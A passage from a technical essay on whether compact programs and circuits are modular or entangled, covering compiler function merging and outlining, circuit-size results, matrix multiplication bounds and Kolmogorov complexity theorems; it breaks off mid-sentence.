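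Merging them takes three steps. The new function first gets a list of arguments that covers both originals, so it has a place for a number of either size. It then gets an extra argument that identifies which of the two jobs the caller wants. Finally, the lines that differ go inside a branch that tests the identifier, while the lines in common appear once. In simplified Python, the result looks like this:

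```
def add(is_32, rest, v32, v64):
    node = new_node()
    if is_32:
        node.small = v32
    else:
        node.large = v64
    node.next = rest
    return node
```

The merged version has 18 per cent fewer machine instructions than the original pair. Like the `add_tax` helper with 1.08 inside it, the merged function has a boundary and a name but does two jobs. A programmer who wanted to link the 32-bit lists differently could not edit the shared line without changing the 64-bit lists too. The functions have become entangled because they reuse the same code. The merged function also has a wider interface than either original, because every call must now supply the identifier and leave room for an argument that the call doesn't use.

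To automate this, Rocha and colleagues borrowed an algorithm that biologists use to compare proteins. The compiler writes each function as a single sequence of instructions. The algorithm lines up the two sequences, inserting gaps to match as many equivalent instructions as possible. Matched stretches appear once in the merged function, and unmatched stretches go behind branches. The compiler merges the two functions only if the merged function and the extra code for calling it are together smaller than the two originals.

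Merging most pairs of functions would make the code larger, because the added branches and arguments take up more space than sharing code saves. The method therefore ranks a function's possible partners by how similar their counts of each type of instruction are, and 89 per cent of successful merges paired a function with its top-ranked candidate. The method found nothing worth merging in a small physics program with 17 functions, but made more than 4,300 merges in a program with 14,191 functions.

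The average saving was 6 per cent and the best was 25 per cent. LLVM's existing method, which merges only functions that are effectively identical, saved 1.4 per cent on the same programs. Rocha, Petoumenos and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Function Merging in the SSA Form*, raised the average to between 7.9 and 9.7 per cent by removing a preparatory step that made functions almost 75 per cent longer on average. The older method often could not fully reverse this lengthening. In one example it merged functions of nine and ten instructions into one of 50, although a human expert could have merged them and saved about 20 per cent. Whether entangling two functions saves space can therefore depend on the quality of the method as well as on the functions.

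### Moving repeated code into new functions

Outlining is the opposite of inlining. The compiler finds instruction sequences that occur in several places, moves one copy of each into a new function, and replaces every occurrence with a call. *An Experience with Code-Size Optimization for Production iOS Mobile Applications* (Chabbi, Lin and Barik, 2021) describes its use at Uber, whose iPhone app for passengers had repeatedly come close to Apple's size limit for downloads over a mobile network.

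In a typical repeated sequence, one instruction copies an address from one of the processor's registers to another, and a second calls a routine that records that the program has finished with an object. One version of this sequence occurs about 46,300 times. Outlining it replaces the two instructions at each occurrence with a single call to a new function. Each instruction is four bytes long, so this saves about 185,000 bytes and adds eight for the new function. Single instructions also repeat often, but the compiler doesn't outline them because a call would be just as long.

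With five rounds of outlining over the whole program, the passenger app's code shrank by 23 per cent, from 114.5 to 88.4 megabytes. Uber's apps for drivers and for food delivery shrank by 17 and 19 per cent. Chabbi and colleagues had also tried other ways to remove duplicated code from the passenger app:

| Method | Code saved |
|---|---|
| Outlining a few standard patterns in the Swift compiler | 0.41% |
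| Merging identical functions | less than 0.9% |
| Merging similar functions by sequence alignment | 2% |
| Outlining repeated machine code across the whole program | 23% |

This comparison of merging and outlining is fairer than comparing averages from separate papers, because all four methods worked on the same app. Outlining did so much better because the repeats were mostly exact but very short. Sequences of two instructions were the most common, and whole functions were seldom alike. The number of repeats of the nth most common sequence was roughly proportional to 1/n, much like the references to shared subroutines that Veldhuizen counted.

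In Uber's app, outlining replaced about 4.7 million instruction sequences with calls to 259,000 new functions. On average, each new function was used about 18 times and was between three and four instructions long. The compiler made the app smaller by creating reusable parts, but few of them correspond to a job that a programmer would recognise. An outlined function may replace code from many source files and has no single place in the source. Uber's developers sometimes saw such a function at the top of a crash report and wrongly blamed outlining for the crash.

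Module boundaries also limited the savings. The normal build process compiled each of the app's 476 modules separately. When Chabbi and colleagues outlined code only within modules, the result was 100.5 megabytes, nearly 14 per cent larger than with outlining across the whole program, because each module had to keep its own copy of fragments that others also used. The smallest version of this app that the method found shared those fragments across modules.

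Part of the saving comes from removing waste that earlier stages of compilation introduced. Many repeats are memory-management code that the compiler inserts automatically for Swift, the app's main language. The longest repeat, 279 instructions that occur three times, arose because the compiler had made three specialised copies of one function. A program already written as compactly as possible would have less code to outline, so the 23 per cent doesn't measure how much reuse a shortest program would contain.

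Researchers have reported similar savings outside Uber. Liu, Farooq and colleagues (2023) reported that their own method saved 18.4 per cent on iPhone apps. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Calibro*, found that up to 25 per cent of the code in popular Android apps was redundant, and removed more than 15 per cent on average by outlining.

Shared code does not have to be a function. An ordinary call interferes with the stack, the area of memory where functions keep temporary data, so outlining usually has to skip repeated code that manipulates the stack. *DeduBB* (Ananda, Afarin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the call with a short "save-and-jump" sequence, which lets several functions run one shared copy of a block. This reduced the code of very large data-centre programs by up to 25.8 per cent. It reduced smaller test programs by 1.55 to 18.63 per cent, although some of them had already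 been through other size-reducing methods. The shared block belongs to several functions at once, so this is a clear case of reuse without a separate module.

Compilers can combine these methods. *Idempotent Slices with Applications to Code-Size Reduction* (2026) compares function merging, LLVM's outliner and a technique that outlines the instructions needed to compute a particular value. Using all three together saved more space than any one alone. In the same program, a compiler set for small size can fold a function into its only caller, merge two similar functions and create thousands of new shared fragments. The boundaries in the compiled code then depend on which code repeats, and may have little to do with how the source divides the work.

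### Finding the functions again

This rearrangement causes trouble for people who have only the finished machine code, such as analysts checking whether a suspicious program contains known malware. Their tools often look for functions and compare them with those from other programs. Inlining changes where functions begin and end, which functions call which, and the pattern of branches inside each one.

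Abusabha and colleagues tested 20 machine-learning models on five such tasks. In one task, six models judged whether two pieces of machine code came from the same source function. When the compiler had inlined other functions into one of the two, the models' recall, the share of true matches they found, fell by 6.2 per cent on average. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of reported matches that were correct, fell by 3.6 per cent. Unusual compiler settings could raise the share of inlined functions to 79.64 per cent and made matching harder still. But one model that predicts function names did slightly better after inlining, apparently because the inlined code gave it more context.

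The losses can be much larger. *N2NMatcher* (2026) cites an earlier study in which four tools performed 30 to 40 per cent worse on functions affected by inlining. Inlining also affects tools that try to recover a program's modules from its call graph. *Towards an Oracle for Binary Decomposition Under Compilation Variance* (2025) examines how inlining changes that graph and therefore the modules the tools recover.

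The code for a job can remain separate from other code even after the boundary around it is gone. A compiler may copy a function's body into its caller almost unchanged, like the version of the till program that multiplies by 0.9 and then by 1.2. Abusabha and colleagues could tell which functions had been inlined where because the compiler had recorded it in debugging information, which released programs often lack. Without such a record, one tool cited in *N2NMatcher* looks for repeated fragments, since inlining a function with several callers leaves several copies. This method is of little help with functions that had only one caller, which are the ones compilers most readily inline to save space.

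## Can one circuit do two jobs with fewer parts than two circuits?

A compiler can only rearrange the code it receives, so it misses any design that does two jobs in a new way. Boolean circuits are simple enough for people to look for such designs, and sometimes to prove that none exists. A circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which takes in two bits and outputs one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if the two differ. There are 16 possible two-input gates, and the size of a circuit is the number of gates it contains.

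One gate's output can feed any number of later gates without requiring extra gates. Gate counts therefore leave out the names, calls and end markers that lengthen a modular program. If one circuit does two jobs with fewer gates than two circuits, the reduction comes from shared work or a better data format.

### The sum and the carry

A full adder adds three bits, a, b and c, as in one column of addition on paper, where c is the digit carried over from the previous column. It outputs the sum bit for this column and the carry for the next. In Python, `^` stands for XOR, `&` for AND and `|` for OR:

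```
differ = a ^ b
sum_bit = differ ^ c
carry = (a & b) | (differ & c)
```

The first two lines compute the sum bit with two gates. The first and third lines compute the carry with four, which is the minimum. Separate circuits would take six gates, but the three lines together take five because both jobs use `differ`. *SAT-based Circuit Local Improvement* (Kulikov, Pechenev and Slezkin, 2021) lists five gates as optimal.

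The shared gate computes whether a and b differ, which is neither the sum nor the carry. An engineer who divided the work into a sum module and a carry module would have no reason to make this gate a third module. Changing `differ` to alter one output would alter the other too. The five gates do split neatly into two half adders and an OR gate. A half adder uses two gates to compute whether two bits differ and whether both are 1. The full adder therefore reuses a recognisable part, but each copy helps produce both the sum and the carry.

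To add two n-bit numbers, a circuit can use a half adder for the last column and a full adder for each of the others, which takes 2 + 5(n − 1) = 5n − 3 gates. According to Sergeev (2026), in *Complexity of basic boolean operators for digital circuit design*, N. P. Red'kin proved that no smaller circuit exists. For 32-bit numbers, the column-by-column design with 157 gates is therefore as small as possible. Merging neighbouring columns saves no gates, even though longer numbers have more columns to merge.

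In other cases, a designer could easily name the shared work. The table uses Sergeev's formulas for the best circuits known, and its last two rows are for 32-bit numbers.

| Two jobs | Separate circuits | One circuit | Shared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum and carry of three bits | 2 + 4 = 6 | 5 | Whether two of the bits differ |
| Larger and smaller of two numbers | 189 + 189 = 378 | 221 | Comparing the numbers |
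| Adding 1 or subtracting 1, on command | 62 + 62 = 124, plus gates to choose the result | 93 | The chain of carries |

The largest saving in the table comes from sharing the comparison, which is an obvious module. Once a circuit has determined which number is larger, it needs only a few gates per bit to pick out both results.

### A different format on the wires

Suppose a circuit has to count how many of n bits are 1. A full adder replaces three bits from one column with a sum bit in the same column and a carry in the next, so each adder reduces the number of bits by one. Counting n bits therefore takes about n full adders, or 5n gates. For 16 bits, the standard design has 63 gates.

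Demenkov, Kojevnikov and colleagues (2010), in *New upper bounds on the Boolean circuit complexity of symmetric functions*, reduced this to 4.5n + o(n), where o(n) is a term that becomes negligible compared with n. They changed what some of the wires carry. When one part of the circuit passes two bits p and q to another, the usual format uses one wire for each. In the new format, one wire carries p and the other carries p XOR q. No information is lost, as with the agent's recoded memory of the door and the rain. A full adder starts by computing the XOR of two of its inputs, so an adder that receives p and q in the new format doesn't need a gate for that step.

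The difficulty is that each block must also produce its outputs in the new format. Two chained full adders, which add five bits x1 to x5, take ten gates. If x1 XOR x2 and x4 XOR x5 arrive ready-made, the two adders need eight. But their two carries have to leave as a pair in the new format, and an extra XOR gate for that would bring the total to nine. The following version manages with eight:

```
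# pair1 = x1 ^ x2 and pair2 = x4 ^ x5 arrive ready-made
mixed = pair1 | (x2 ^ x3)
s = pair1 ^ x3
carry1 = mixed ^ s
sum_bit = s ^ pair2
carries_differ = mixed ^ ((x4 ^ s) & ~pair2)
```

The sign `~` reverses a bit, and an AND gate with one input reversed still counts as a single gate. The value `mixed` is 1 unless the first three bits are all equal, and it helps produce both `carry1` and `carries_differ`. The second adder's carry doesn't appear on any wire, so an engineer who wanted to see it would have to XOR two outputs.

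The whole circuit needs about 4.5n gates. About n/2 gates put the original bits into the new format, about n/2 blocks use eight gates each, and one gate at the end converts back. For 16 bits, *Smaller Circuits for Bit Addition* (Goncharov, Kulikov and Levtsov, 2025) gives a design with 59 gates, four fewer than the standard one. The paper also extends the method to bits with different place values, which makes circuits for multiplying two numbers about 10 per cent smaller.

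The two adders inside each block are entangled, but the blocks are still modules. Each has a boundary, they repeat along the circuit, and they all use the same format. The circuit became smaller because its designers chose a better interface between blocks, and only the circuit's edges need extra parts for conversion.

A search program can also find the unusual design without anyone thinking about formats. Kulikov and colleagues wrote a program that takes a circuit and tries to replace small groups of its gates with smaller groups that do the same thing. Like simulated evolution, this search isn't biased toward designs that people find natural. The program started from the standard 12-gate circuit for counting five bits and found the optimal 11-gate circuit, which contains the eight-gate block, in less than seven seconds.

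Knowledge about the data can save gates too. Sergeev points out that if all the 1s are next to each other, the three bits entering a full adder are never 1, 0, 1. The adder then needs only four gates, and the whole count needs about 4n gates. This is like tailoring a copy of a function to the place that uses it.

Sergeev's March 2026 survey still lists 4.5n gates as the best general result and 2.5n as the best proven lower bound. For 1,000 bits, the smallest circuit therefore has between about 2,500 and 4,500 gates, and nobody knows how modular it is. Exhaustive search can't close the gap. When Kulikov and colleagues wrote, checking whether a function had a circuit of a given size was infeasible for 13 gates or more.

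### Several copies for about the price of one

A program can call the same function twice, but a circuit must produce all its answers together. Even so, Dietmar Uhlig (1974) and Wolfgang Paul (1976) proved that a circuit can often compute a function f on two unrelated inputs with fewer gates than two separate copies of the circuit for f. Paul showed that there are arbitrarily complex functions for which computing two answers takes barely more gates than computing one. Uhlig showed that for the hardest functions, even computing many answers can take about as many gates as computing one. These results are known as mass production theorems.

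The hardest functions are those whose tables of answers have no pattern to exploit. A function of m bits has a table with 2^m entries, and almost all such functions need a number of gates proportional to 2^m/m. It is surprising that two copies of a function with no pattern could share any gates when their inputs are unrelated.

Uhlig's method splits the table. Let f₀ be the half that applies when the first input bit is 0, and f₁ the half that applies when it is 1. A circuit for either half needs about half as many gates as one for f. The designer builds three such circuits, one for f₀, one for f₁ and one for f₀ XOR f₁, which is just another table of the same size. Now suppose that two requests arrive:

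- If one request needs f₀ and the other needs f₁, each goes to its own circuit.
- If both need f₀, the first goes to the f₀ circuit. The second goes to the other two circuits, and the XOR of their answers is the value of f₀ that it needs. The method handles two requests for f₁ in the same way.

Three half-size circuits thus replace four, so doing the work of two copies takes about 1.5 times as many gates as a single copy, instead of twice as many. If the designer divides the table into 16 pieces, 17 circuits of one-sixteenth the size are enough, which is about 6 per cent more gates than a single copy. The gates that direct the requests add to this, but their share shrinks as the table grows.

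Sergeev works through a related case in which the table itself is part of the input. Looking up one entry in a table of n bits takes about 2n gates, so two independent look-ups would take about 4n. Uhlig's method does both with about 3n. Sergeev also cites a more complicated construction that handles up to n/log³ n look-ups (about 130 for a table of a million bits) with a number of gates proportional to n. *Productionizing Quantum Mass Production* (2025) proves a similar result for quantum circuits, and there the number of copies can grow faster than any fixed power of the number of input bits.

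Mass production is a much clearer case of entanglement than the adder. No part of the circuit belongs to either request, and the circuit for f₀ XOR f₁ computes a value that isn't the answer to either one. But the method gets its large savings from functions with no pattern, whose circuits are already enormous. A competent policy with a short program is a very different kind of function, and the theorems don't guarantee any saving for it.

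### Independent problems that are cheaper together

The copies in mass production all compute the same function, but in 1973 Volker Strassen asked about pairs of problems that might have nothing in common. The problems are bilinear, meaning that each output is a sum of products, each of which multiplies a number from one list by a number from another. Matrix multiplication is the best-known example. The difficulty of a problem is measured by the smallest number of multiplications needed, not counting multiplications by fixed constants. Additions are not counted either.

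Strassen asked whether solving two such problems with separate inputs always takes exactly as much computation as solving each on its own. The belief that it does became known as the direct sum conjecture. In 1981, Feig and Winograd asked whether every optimal method for the pair must solve the two problems separately, which is almost exactly the question of whether the most efficient program is modular.

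The coefficients of a bilinear problem form a three-dimensional array of numbers, called a tensor. The tensor's rank is the minimum number of multiplications a bilinear algorithm needs to solve the problem. Combining two independent problems gives a larger tensor with the two originals as blocks on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. For ordinary matrices, the rank of such a combination is always the sum of the two ranks. The conjecture held that this is also true for three-dimensional tensors.

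Shitov's *A counterexample to Strassen's direct sum conjecture* (2017, published in *Acta Mathematica* in 2019) proved that computing two separate problems together can take fewer multiplications than computing each on its own. The proof starts with a large tensor that is the sum of a limited number of random products, so it takes few multiplications to compute. Its two diagonal blocks are the cores of the two problems, and the rest is an unwanted part that mixes their variables. Shitov then enlarges each problem with many extra pieces that take one multiplication each, chosen so that combinations of them can cancel the unwanted part. A joint method can compute the mixed tensor and cancel the unwanted part using products it needs anyway. Separate methods can't do this, so together they need more multiplications.

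This refutes both versions of the conjecture, since the optimal method for these pairs can't consist of two separate methods. But the proof only shows that such pairs exist for "sufficiently large" tensors. It doesn't present a pair that anyone would want to compute, and it guarantees a saving of only one multiplication. *Upper Bounds on the Strassen CP Rank Gap and Symmetric Rank Gap* (2026) notes that Shitov has since reported counterexamples to the corresponding conjecture for symmetric tensors.

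For many simpler problems, solving two together takes as many multiplications as solving them separately. Ja'Ja' and Takche showed in 1986 that this holds whenever either problem's tensor has a dimension of at most two. *Rank and Border Rank Additivity of Complex Tensors with a Hankel Summand* (2026) proves the same when one tensor is a Hankel tensor, whose entries depend only on the sum of their indices, whatever the other tensor is. Multiplying two independent pairs of 2×2 matrices requires exactly 14 multiplications, seven for each pair. According to *Simultaneous Matrix Multiplication by Tensor Contraction Aggregation* (2026), it was still an open problem in October 2026 whether computing independent matrix products together can ever take fewer multiplications than computing them separately.

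### 49 multiplications or 48

A single matrix product is a more practical comparison because it has a natural modular solution. The usual method for 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries in the result. In 1969, Strassen found a method that takes seven. It adds and subtracts entries, multiplies the results, then combines the seven products. One of these products, (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), contributes to both the top left and bottom right entries of the result, much as `differ` contributes to both the sum and the carry.

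One can multiply two 4×4 matrices by treating each as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks. Strassen's method needs seven products of blocks, and each of those takes seven multiplications by the same method, for a total of 49. No 2×2 method uses fewer than seven multiplications, so nesting one inside another always takes at least 49.

In May 2025, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that combines language models with evolutionary search, found a better method, which uses 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers, according to the announcement as quoted by the Lean prover community (2025). *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) converted it into an equivalent method with only rational coefficients. In October 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026)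 still gave 48 as the record for any number system where numbers can be halved. In systems where 1 + 1 = 0, such as binary arithmetic, the record is 47.

The 48-multiplication method saves one multiplication but needs many more additions. Dumas and colleagues reduced its other operations from 315 to 204, while the nested method needs only 156. If every operation counts equally, the modular, nested method is better, taking 49 + 156 = 205 steps compared with 48 + 204 = 252 for the newer one.

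The order reverses for very large matrices, where a computer applies either method to blocks, then to blocks within those blocks, and so on. For matrices with n rows, the newer method needs about 7.4 × n^2.7925 operations and the nested one about 5.7 × n^2.8074. On these figures, the newer method needs fewer operations only when the matrices have more than about 24 million rows. Rewriting both methods in the forms known to use the fewest operations lowers that threshold to about 4,500 rows. At that scale the entangled method is itself a reusable module, since the computer applies the same 48 products at every level.

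Work by an internal OpenAI model in 2026 suggests that the best exponent for matrix multiplication is 9/4, not 2 as mathematicians had long suspected. An exponent of 2 would mean that multiplying large matrices takes hardly longer than writing them down. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained in October how to reach 9/4. OpenAI released a preprint on 24 November that claims the exponent is exactly 9/4 and includes a machine-checked proof of part of the argument, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). The exponent describes growth for large matrices, so it doesn't settle the smallest number of multiplications for 4×4 matrices, which remains unknown.

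Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that the same preprint shows that a Boolean circuit checking whether all the items in a list are different needs a number of gates that grows faster than the length of the list. Every earlier lower bound for problems of this kind was only proportional to the length. Counting the 1s among n bits takes at most about 4.5n gates, so this result doesn't narrow the gap for counting.

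### Smaller circuits can need longer programs

A circuit has to include every copy of a repeated part, but a program can describe the part once and repeat it in a loop. A circuit that adds two million-bit numbers has about five million gates. A program that prints the circuit's wiring diagram needs only a description of the full adder, a rule for connecting the copies, and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits.

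Gate count and program length can therefore rank the same designs in opposite orders. For a million bits, the new wire format removes about 500,000 gates from the counting circuit. But in an ordinary programming language, it makes the program that prints the circuit slightly longer, because the eight-gate block and the conversions at the edges take more code to describe than a full adder.

The same is probably true of the matrix methods. Strassen's seven products involve 36 non-zero coefficients, and a program can use them at both levels. The sparsest version of the 48-multiplication method that Dumas and colleagues found has 624. Some of these repeat, since the coefficients for the second matrix are those for the first with reordering and sign changes. Even so, a program would probably need far more bits to list them than to list Strassen's 36 and an instruction to apply them twice.

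Circuit results therefore can't settle how the shortest program is organised. That question belongs to algorithmic information theory and its chain rule for the joint length of two descriptions. Circuit results matter more directly for a chip or a neural network that handles each input in a single pass, where every extra copy takes up more gates or units. In mass production, a circuit can evaluate a patternless function on two inputs with about as many gates as it needs for one, but only by entangling the two computations. A program can avoid the duplication by storing the function's table once, in its own module, and calling it twice.

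## What does algorithmic information theory say about the structure of a shortest program?

Algorithmic information theory is about the lengths of programs. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* points out that work in this area usually ignores their internal structure. Even so, some theorems about length limit how much shorter a program can get by merging its parts. The most useful of these is the chain rule.

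### Making x, then making y from it

The chain rule compares the shortest program that prints two strings, x and y, with a program that works in two stages. Let x* be a shortest program for x, and let K(y | x*) be the length of the shortest program that prints y when it can also read x*. Then

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x*) + O(1)

where O(1) is an error that never exceeds some fixed number of bits, whatever x and y are. Chaitin, in *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory*, proved this in 1975 for self-delimiting programs, in which the bits themselves show where the program ends. K therefore already includes the end marker that every module needs.

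One half of the proof builds the two-stage program. A machine reads x* and runs it to get x. It then reads a second program, runs it with x* as input to get y, and prints the pair. The two programs need no separator because each marks its own end. Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) works out the case where programs don't mark their own ends. The combined program then has to start with the length of x*, which takes about 40 extra bits when x* is a million bits long.

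The other half shows that no program for the pair can be shorter than this by more than a fixed amount. If coin tosses choose the bits of a program, a particular program of l bits has probability 2^(−l), and the programs that print x followed by any second string have a total probability of roughly 2^(−K(x)). A machine that already has x* can consider only those programs and give them new codes about K(x) bits shorter. If the shortest program for the pair has 10,000 bits and K(x) is 4,000, its new code has about 6,000 bits, which is enough to produce y from x*.

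Making x and then making y from it is therefore always a nearly shortest way to make both. This guarantees a boundary between the stages, but little else. In the proof, the machine finds the programs to rename by running all possible programs in parallel, so the second stage may be a huge search plus a 6,000-bit position in a list. The second stage may also depend on every detail of x, and then replacing the first stage would ruin y.

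### What merging can save

The saving from describing two strings together is their mutual information, which Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, write as

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

By the chain rule, the saving from merging the two programs equals K(y) − K(y | x*), up to a constant. If x* doesn't help describe y, the saving is at most a fixed number of bits, however long the programs are.

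In circuits, merging unrelated jobs can save gates or multiplications by avoiding repeated work, as in mass production and Shitov's counterexample. Merging can shorten a program only if the outputs share information, and a program can use that information in several jobs without merging them.

The fixed amounts add up when there are many parts. Suppose a program prints 1,000 strings, each with a K of 10,000 bits and each unrelated to all the earlier ones combined. If the constant were 50 bits, merging everything could save up to 49,950 bits, or about 0.5 per cent of the total. If each string had a K of only 100 bits, the same maximum saving would be about half the program. The theorem therefore allows entanglement among many tiny parts, as the break-even rule does, but it rules out large savings from merging a few large, unrelated ones.

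A planner and a world model are not unrelated, however, and a policy outputs neither of them. It outputs only actions. The relevant question is how much length a program adds by making some intermediate string w, such as a map, on the way to its output D. The chain rule answers this too, because it gives the length of the pair in either order:

K(w) + K(D | w*) = K(D) + K(w | D*), up to a constant

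The left side is the length of a program that makes w first. It exceeds K(D) by K(w | D*), the number of bits needed to specify w to someone who already has a shortest program for D. Making a map first adds 5,000 bits if the map includes 5,000 bits of street names that have no effect on the output, but it adds almost nothing if a short procedure can compute the whole map from the output. So a nearly shortest program can contain an explicit intermediate result if the output determines that result.

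These equations apply to finite strings, such as a table of a policy's actions over its first t steps. They don't carry over directly to a policy that has to handle infinitely many inputs. The renaming step in the proof relies on recognising a program for a string by running it. Grünwald and Vitányi note that a computer can do this, but cannot check that a program agrees with a given function on infinitely many inputs.

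### Does a modular language cost only a constant more?

A quick argument suggests that requiring modularity adds relatively little to the length of the shortest program for a complex behaviour. Consider a general-purpose language in which every program must consist of modules with declared interfaces. K, the length of the shortest program, varies between general-purpose languages by at most a constant, and for a complex enough behaviour that constant is small relative to K.

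The trouble is the program that this argument supplies. It is simply the other language's program with a fixed interpreter in front. In the modular language, it looks like this:

```
def run(program):
    ...  # a fixed interpreter for the other language

run("0110100111010001...")
```

The interpreter is a proper module with a name, a boundary and a simple interface, but it makes the program modular in name only, because it is the same for every behaviour and everything specific to this behaviour is in the string. If the original program entangled its planner with its world model, the string entangles them in the same way. A programmer still can't replace one without affecting the other, just as nobody could change the tax alone when the helper `add_tax` contained 1.08.

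The argument applies equally well to a language that forbids function definitions, or to one that requires every program to be a single tangled block, as long as an interpreter can be written in it. Since the argument implies that every programming style adds little to a program's length, it cannot show that the shortest programs have one style rather than another.

A stricter language might ban long, unexplained strings, but then the constant is no longer guaranteed. Bédard points out that being able to run every program is not enough for the theorem. One of his examples is a universal machine that accepts a program only as a row of 1s whose length is the program's number, which makes programs exponentially longer. A language that required a 10-bit label on every 100 bits of data would make the string 10 per cent longer, so the added length would grow with the program. The quick argument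 therefore has a problem either way. A language that accepts opaque strings adds only a constant but doesn't ensure real modularity, and the theorem doesn't limit how much longer programs could be in a language that does.

Doubrovinski's (2025) measure of the distance between programs, in *When are two algorithms the same?*, supports this view of the interpreter. It uses translators, which turn any program into one with the same behaviour. For any two equivalent programs, some translator swaps those two and leaves all others unchanged, so a translator between them exists whatever their structure. But a short translator cannot store two long programs, so it has to rely on features of their code. The distance between two programs is therefore the complexity of the most complex translator in a chain from one to the other, minimised over all such chains. One short translator can add the interpreter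 to any program, so the wrapped program stays close to the original, however long the string is. In general, though, two equivalent programs can be arbitrarily far apart. If there were a maximum distance, a finite set of translators would be enough to list every program with a given behaviour, which is impossible.

The theory does offer one way to divide a description in two. *Meaningful Information* notes that a shortest description can take the form of a machine followed by a program for that machine to interpret. Vitányi and others use such divisions to separate the regular part of some data from the random part. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that the regular part is the simplest model that keeps the whole description as short as possible. A planner and a world model are both patterns, so both would fall in the regular part, and the division would not separate them from each other.

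### No room for repeated conventions

A shortest program cannot itself be compressed by more than a fixed number of bits. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) states that applying an algorithm A to a string raises its complexity by at most a constant that depends on A. Let x* be a shortest program for x, and let A be the procedure "run this program". Applying A to x* produces x, so K(x) ≤ K(x*) + c. Since K(x) is the length of x*, the complexity of x* is at least its length minus c. If x* could be compressed by 1,000 bits, the compressed version plus a short instruction to unpack and run it would be a shorter program for x.

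A shortest program cannot contain an interface convention that wastes more bits in total than the code to remove it would add. Suppose a program has 1,000 two-bit fields, each holding one of three equally likely answers. The fields take up 2,000 bits, but the answers need only about 1,585. If a packing routine takes fewer than 415 bits, the program was not the shortest. The same rule applies to a header that is identical on every call.

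Even end markers can be redundant. Chaitin shows that the most complex strings of n bits have a K of n + K(n), up to a constant, where K(n) is the number of bits needed to specify the length. If a program contains two unrelated strings of this kind with the same length, it needs to encode their length only once. For lengths of around a million bits with no special pattern, this saves 20 bits or slightly more.

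But an incompressible program can still use a convention that it states once. A compressed folder of well-organised source code also looks like random bits, and the modules reappear when someone unpacks it. A shortest program could be a short unpacker followed by such a folder. By the formula for intermediate results, with the source code as w, this makes the program longer by the number of bits needed to specify the source given a shortest program for the output. Arbitrary names and layout would add length, while a division into modules that follows from the behaviour by a simple rule would add almost none. Whether the program counts as modular may then depend on whether one looks at it before or after unpacking.

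Nobody can settle whether the shortest programs are modular or entangled by examining a large example, because nobody could prove that the example was a shortest program. One of Bédard's exercises is to show that a system of axioms cannot prove any program to be the shortest for its output if the program is much longer than the complexity of the axioms. Bédard supposes, for illustration, that the standard axioms of set theory have a complexity of 5,000 bits. Mathematicians using those axioms could then never prove that a million-bit program was the shortest for its output, even if it was.

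### How many nearly shortest programs are there?

Chaitin proved that the number of shortest programs for a behaviour x stays below a fixed limit, however complex x is. More generally, at most about 2^c programs for x are within c bits of the shortest, up to a constant factor that is the same for every x. So although there seem to be far more entangled ways to write a program than modular ones, we can't conclude from this that a shortest program is probably entangled. That inference would be reasonable if each behaviour had a vast number of shortest programs.

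An output can have only a few programs close to the shortest length, because if it had many, it would also have an even shorter one. Suppose coin tosses choose a program's bits, and let P(x) be the probability that the program prints x. A machine can run all programs in parallel, keep a running total of the probability of each output, and assign short codewords to outputs with large totals. The codeword for x has about −log₂ P(x) bits and serves as a program for x, so K(x), the length of the shortest program for x, cannot be much larger than that. P(x) is therefore at most a constant times 2^(−K(x)). Each program within c bits of the shortest contributes at least 2^(−K(x)−c) to P(x), so x can have only about 2^c of them.

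Many of these nearly shortest programs are the same program with padding. Adding an instruction to skip the next 100 bits, followed by any 100-bit string, gives 2^100 programs that do the same thing and are only slightly more than 100 bits longer than the original. There can therefore be many nearly shortest programs but few designs, so counting the programs doesn't show that most designs are entangled.

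Small differences in length can still matter a great deal when a process picks programs at random. If coin tosses choose every bit, a particular program with 30 extra bits of interface comes up about a billion times less often than a particular version without them. This favours the entangled program only if it is shorter.

### The smallest circuit hides its source

Cryptographers have studied the related problem of obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but reveals as little as possible about how it works. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001) proved that no method can turn every program into a black box, which reveals only what a user could learn by running it. They also proposed a weaker standard. If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, nobody should be able to tell which of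 them an obfuscated circuit came from.

A simple but extremely slow method meets this standard. It goes through all circuits in a fixed order and outputs the first one of the given size that computes the same function. It can also search from the smallest circuits up and output the smallest equivalent one, in which case the original circuits can differ in size. Suppose one engineer builds a full adder from separate circuits for the sum and the carry, using six gates, and another builds it from two half adders and an OR gate, using five. The method turns both into the same five-gate circuit, so nobody can tell from the result which design it came from.

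A smallest circuit can be readable even though it is the output of an obfuscator, because the method hides only the differences between the sources. If the fixed order puts the second engineer's design ahead of the other five-gate full adders, the method outputs that design, which splits into recognisable parts. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) also defines its standard by comparison, requiring the output to reveal no more than any other circuit of similar size for the same function. If every small circuit for a function reveals the same structure, an obfuscator can meet this standard and leave that structure visible.

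The same reasoning applies to shortest programs, although no algorithm can find them in general. The alphabetically first shortest program depends only on the output and the programming language, so any modules in it must come from those and not from how a particular programmer divided the work. Such a program could still be either modular or tangled.

### Combining two short programs

Two nearly shortest programs for the same data might each have parts that the other lacks. In *Toward Interoperability of Minimal Programs*, Wentworth asks whether a third program could contain the parts of both without being noticeably longer. In one of his examples, the data D is a record of a person's behaviour. One program first generates S₁, a library for simulating physics, and then uses it to generate D. The other does the same with S₂, a library for modelling agents with their beliefs, preferences and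 plans.

Wentworth assumes that both programs are nearly as short as possible, and ignores terms that grow only with the logarithm of the length. Then

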